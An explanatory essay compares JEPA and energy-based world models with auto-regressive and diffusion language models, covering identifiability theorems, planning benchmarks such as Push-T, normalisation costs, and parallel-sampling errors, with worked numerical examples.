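A guardrail about distance needs a world model whose numbers contain information about distance. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proved that LeJEPA, one kind of JEPA, recovers the true variables behind its images under certain conditions. LeJEPA trains an encoder to give similar numbers to related views, such as neighbouring video frames. It also pushes the numbers towards a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) to stop the encoder from giving everything the same numbers.

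Let z be the true variables, such as positions and speeds, and z′ their values in the next frame. The theorem assumes that the variables are Gaussian and independent of one another, and that each changes according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) · noise

where ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between frames. Under these conditions, training reaches its best possible score only if the encoder's numbers are a rotation or reflection of the true variables.

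The proof splits each learned variable into a linear part, a quadratic part, and so on. Between neighbouring frames, the linear part has a correlation of ρ, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³. If ρ is 0.9 and a variable's variance is four-fifths linear and one-fifth quadratic, its correlation is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.882, less than the 0.9 of a purely linear variable. Training favours similar values for neighbouring frames, so it removes the quadratic and higher parts.

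This is a strong result for a method that never sees the true variables. But Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among worlds with independent variables, stable statistics and additive noise, only Gaussian ones give this guarantee. Many real variables, such as whether a door is open, aren't Gaussian. The researchers argue that important variables often combine many small influences and so tend towards a bell curve, but they acknowledge that this is an argument and not evidence. Another of their theorems allows for imperfect training but still assumes a Gaussian world.

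They tested the theory on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When they sampled the joint angles from a Gaussian distribution, the true angles explained up to 95 per cent of the variance in the encoder's output. When the images came from a program moving the arm towards goals, the figure never exceeded 50 per cent. Predicting the angles from the encoder's output worked better, explaining about 80 per cent of the variance for each joint in the best case. The goal-directed data broke several of the theorem's assumptions at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from the non-Gaussian angles.

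Klindt and colleagues therefore recommend training on data from something like random exploration. Such data is easy to collect with a simulated arm, but collecting it by driving a car at random in traffic would be unsafe.

The remaining rotation matters for guardrails. Suppose the true variables are the robot's speed and its distance from a person. After a 45-degree rotation, one learned number is proportional to speed plus distance and the other to speed minus distance, so a safety rule can't use either one as the distance. *DSReg* (2026) points out that under LeJEPA's Gaussian conditions, no criterion based on the distribution alone can separate speed from distance, because the rotated variables have the same distribution as the originals. An engineer could separate the two with a few examples in which the distance is known.

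Another theorem by Klindt and colleagues shows that planning with the learned variables gives the same plans as planning with the true ones, but only if the costs don't change under rotation. The distance between the current state and a goal state meets this condition if both go through the same encoder, but a limit on a single variable, such as speed, generally doesn't. The theorem also assumes the effects of actions are known, and the researchers say a real system must still learn them.

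### How well do current world models plan?

In the same month, *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) tested existing world models on shared tasks. LeCun and Balestriero were also co-authors. In Push-T, a simulated agent pushes a block into a target position, and in OGB-Cube, a simulated robot handles a cube. The table gives success rates under conditions similar to those in training.

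| Method | Push-T | OGB-Cube |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel (a JEPA) | 94% | 72% |
| PLDM (a JEPA) | 78% | 62% |
| DINO-WM (planning with a ready-made image encoder) | 92% | 86% |
| Behaviour cloning | 75% | 84% |
| TD-MPC2 (planning with predicted rewards) | 12% | 4% |

LeWorldModel did best on the block-pushing task. On the cube task, behaviour cloning, the robotics counterpart of next-token prediction, beat both JEPAs without planning. The results therefore don't show a general advantage for planning with a JEPA.

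TD-MPC2's search may have exploited errors in its predictions. Maes and colleagues suspect that it chose actions unlike those in its training data, for which its predictions were wrong. They trained it only on recordings for this comparison, whereas its designers let it learn from the results of its own actions.

The models also performed badly when appearances changed. In a separate set of Push-T tests, LeWorldModel succeeded 50.8 per cent of the time with no changes, 12 per cent when the agent's colour changed, and 6 per cent when the background colour changed. PLDM's results were similar, except that changing the agent's shape didn't hurt its performance. DINO-WM was less sensitive to colour, but it succeeded only 20 per cent of the time even with no changes.

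Prediction error was also a poor guide to whether a plan would work. The researchers ran 256 trials in each of four settings, from familiar recordings to random movements with altered shapes and colours. The errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped. So a low average error in tests wouldn't justify a particular safety margin for the kitchen robot, especially in a kitchen with a different floor.

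LeCun's point about coverage seems to apply here. A robot can encounter far more combinations of colour, shape and lighting than its training data contains. Tech Times suggested that goal-directed training data might cause the brittleness, since the models had learned Push-T from expert demonstrations. Neither paper tests this, but researchers could train one copy of a model on expert movements and another on random movements, then compare how much each change affects them.

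These are small research models, so their weaknesses may not carry over to the models that LeCun's company, AMI Labs, builds. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, and its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, expected to need about a year to develop something usable in products, according to Tech Times. The lack of a product is therefore not yet evidence against the design.

### Scoring whole texts

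LeCun describes his approach as energy-based. An energy-based model assigns a single number, called energy, to a whole configuration, such as a question and its complete answer. Low energy means the parts fit together, so the model answers by searching for a configuration with low energy.

Turning energies into probabilities is very expensive. The probability of a text y with energy E(y) is

P(y) = exp(−E(y)) / Z

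where Z is the sum of exp(−E) over every possible text. For texts of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the sum has 10¹⁰⁰ terms, so nobody could compute it directly. An auto-regressive model only has to make its probabilities add up to 1 over the vocabulary at each position, which takes 20 sums of 100,000 terms. Miranda (2026), in *Why Energy-Based Models?*, compares this to paying off a debt in instalments instead of all at once.

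LeCun would avoid computing the normalizing constant Z by not using probabilities. Z is the same for every candidate answer, so a system can compare two answers by their energies alone. But it still has to find a good answer among 10¹⁰⁰ candidates, and training becomes harder. If training only lowered the energy of real texts, the model could give everything low energy. Raising the energy of wrong examples can prevent this, but LeCun says this method scales very badly as the number of dimensions grows. He prefers to limit how much of the space can have low energy.

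A model that scores whole texts can go back and change early words as it searches. The scores can still be wrong, though, and the search may find a bad text with a mistakenly low energy. Miranda points out that the checker for Lean proofs works like a hand-built energy function, assigning zero to valid proofs and infinity to invalid ones. An auto-regressive model can use the same reliable checker by proposing proofs until one passes.

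Researchers have also combined the two approaches. Energy-based transformers predict the next token by starting with a guess and improving it over several steps, so they can use more computation on some tokens than on others. *Transformers Energized* reports that they needed about ten times as much computation as ordinary transformers to predict text equally well. They improved 3 per cent faster with each additional unit of computation, but scale would probably have to increase enormously for such a small advantage to make up the tenfold difference.

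Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, used the idea to train language models on their own output, so that its overall statistics match those of real texts. They report that the method was as accurate as reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, without needing a reward or a checker. It addresses exposure bias by changing how the model is trained, while keeping the same kind of generator.

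### Can next-token probabilities look ahead?

*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) proves that an auto-regressive model can represent exactly the same probabilities as an energy-based model. This is true even though energy-based models seem better suited to planning because they score a text's beginning and end together.

Suppose only three answers are possible. "New York" has a weight exp(−E) of 6, and "New Delhi" and "Los Angeles" each have a weight of 2. The total is 10, so "New York" has a probability of 60 per cent. An auto-regressive model has to choose the first word before the second. The answers that begin with "New" have a combined weight of 8, so "New" should have a probability of 80 per cent. After "New", "York" should have a probability of 6/8, or 75 per cent. Multiplying the two gives 60 per cent again.

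In general, the correct score for a next token is

score(next token) = immediate score + V(text so far + next token)

where V is the logarithm of the total weight of all possible continuations. The correct probability of the first word therefore already takes account of everything that could follow it. This fits the experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyme before writing the line that led up to it.

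Computing V explicitly means adding up every continuation, which brings back the enormous sum. Next-token prediction doesn't require this, because Blondel and colleagues show that a model that could represent any function would learn the correct V by minimising the usual training loss. They conclude that the failures on star-shaped graphs came from the difficulty of reaching this minimum, not from the training objective.

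However, real networks can't represent every function. As Blondel and colleagues acknowledge, an auto-regressive network has to estimate the value of all possible futures from only the text so far, whereas an energy-based network can look at the complete text. If working out that value takes many sequential steps, LeCun's objection to fixed computation still applies. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues argue that standard training makes a model commit to one token at each step without exploring the alternatives, and propose a training method that adds lookahead.

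Small errors in the scores also add up. Blondel and colleagues prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models is at most 2T times the largest error in any next-token score, where T is the maximum length. This bound grows linearly with length, not exponentially. Their experiments used only tiny artificial languages, for which they could compute Z exactly. Both kinds of model reached the same minimum loss at nearly the same speed.

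The result also makes LeCun's contrast between auto-regressive and energy-based models less sharp in practice. The reweighting formula for reinforcement learning, which multiplies a model's original probabilities by exp(reward/β), defines an energy-based model. Developers who train a chatbot with reinforcement learning are trying to make an auto-regressive model behave like that energy-based model, because sampling from it directly would be too slow.

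### Filling in many words at once

A diffusion language model generates text by refining many positions in parallel over several rounds. Examples from 2025 include the research model LLaDA, Inception Labs' Mercury and Google DeepMind's Gemini Diffusion. In the most common design, called masked diffusion, every position starts blank. In each round, the network predicts a token for every blank, and the program keeps some of the predictions and leaves the other positions blank.

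*Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model* (Feng, Geng and colleagues, 2025) explains that in standard masked diffusion, a token never changes once the program has kept it, so the model can't go back and correct its mistakes. Other designs start with random tokens and can replace them later, though masked models have generally performed better in comparisons.

Filling several positions at once also creates a new kind of error. Suppose the network predicts both words of one of the three city names in the same round, and correctly gives "New" a probability of 80 per cent and "York" 60 per cent. Because the program draws the two words independently, it may produce "New Angeles" or "Los York". It writes a name that isn't on the list 32 per cent of the time, even though the probabilities for each position are correct. If a text contains ten such names and the program fills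 each in one round, the chance that all ten are on the list is about 2 per cent. The compounding-error formula applies here too, with pairs of words in place of single tokens.

Writing one token per round removes the error from parallel sampling, but also the speed advantage. According to *Breaking AR's Sampling Bottleneck* (2025), this error falls in proportion to 1/T after T rounds, so doubling the rounds halves it. The error is larger when tokens depend more on one another. Extra rounds can't remove errors that come from imperfect training.

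Feng and colleagues show that the number of rounds needed depends on how success is measured. For simple languages in which each token depends on only a few before it, a masked diffusion model can predict tokens nearly as well as possible on average in a number of rounds that doesn't grow with the text's length. Producing a fully correct text is much harder. They construct a language with a vocabulary of 16 tokens in which, for some constant C, a model that uses C·L rounds to write L tokens produces a text with an error more than half the time, even if the network's predictions for each position are perfect.

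For such languages, the number of rounds must grow at least in proportion to length. The theorem doesn't give a value for C, so a diffusion model might still need far fewer rounds than tokens. But each round usually takes more computation than writing one token auto-regressively, because the network processes the whole text again. Feng and colleagues' guarantee of fully correct texts also requires the network's prediction error to shrink as texts get longer, much as an auto-regressive model needs a lower error rate for a longer answer.

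One study compared diffusion and auto-regressive models of the same size on artificial languages, with texts of up to 512 tokens. The diffusion models matched the auto-regressive models' fluency in about 64 rounds and were 1.57 times as fast. The auto-regressive models made no errors, whereas the diffusion models still made some after 2,048 rounds. The test suited auto-regressive models because the rules of these languages generate each text from left to right.

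Feng and colleagues tested a diffusion model with 1.1 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. It became much less accurate when it used fewer rounds than there were tokens in the answer, and only slightly more accurate when it used more. They had no auto-regressive model with the same training to compare it with, so the result doesn't show which kind is better at mathematics. This was a small early model, and larger ones may do better.

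Using fewer rounds also reduces sequential computation. An 80-layer diffusion model that writes 1,000 tokens in 50 rounds runs 4,000 layers in sequence, compared with about 80,000 for an auto-regressive model of the same depth. It therefore has fewer sequential steps available for tasks such as tracking a long list of room swaps.

### Which problems come from writing in order?

Writing from left to right makes some requirements harder to meet. To end a poem with "love", a diffusion model can put that word in the last position and then fill in the rest, while an auto-regressive model has to write the earlier words so that they lead to it. A different order can also make learning easier. For example, models solved the star-shaped graphs when they wrote the path backwards. The puzzle theorem by Lin and colleagues describes another limit of writing in order.

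Generating text in a different order doesn't help with every kind of control. A diffusion model can fill in a poem around a fixed last word, but the poem may still not make sense. Checking grammar may become harder, because the program has to decide whether a text with gaps can still become valid. A diffusion model still needs either good training or an outside check to avoid revealing a customer's details.

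The order in which a model generates text matters less for factual accuracy, since the theorems on hallucination also apply to calibrated diffusion and energy-based models. An objective-driven assistant might avoid false statements if it had a guardrail against unsupported claims. But it would still have to look up any fact it had never learned or say that it didn't know, which a language model can also do.

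Miranda argues that a fair test would compare energy-based and auto-regressive models with the same size, training data and computation. Because so much expensive training has already gone into existing language models, Miranda's group plans to start by converting one into an energy-based model instead of training one from scratch.
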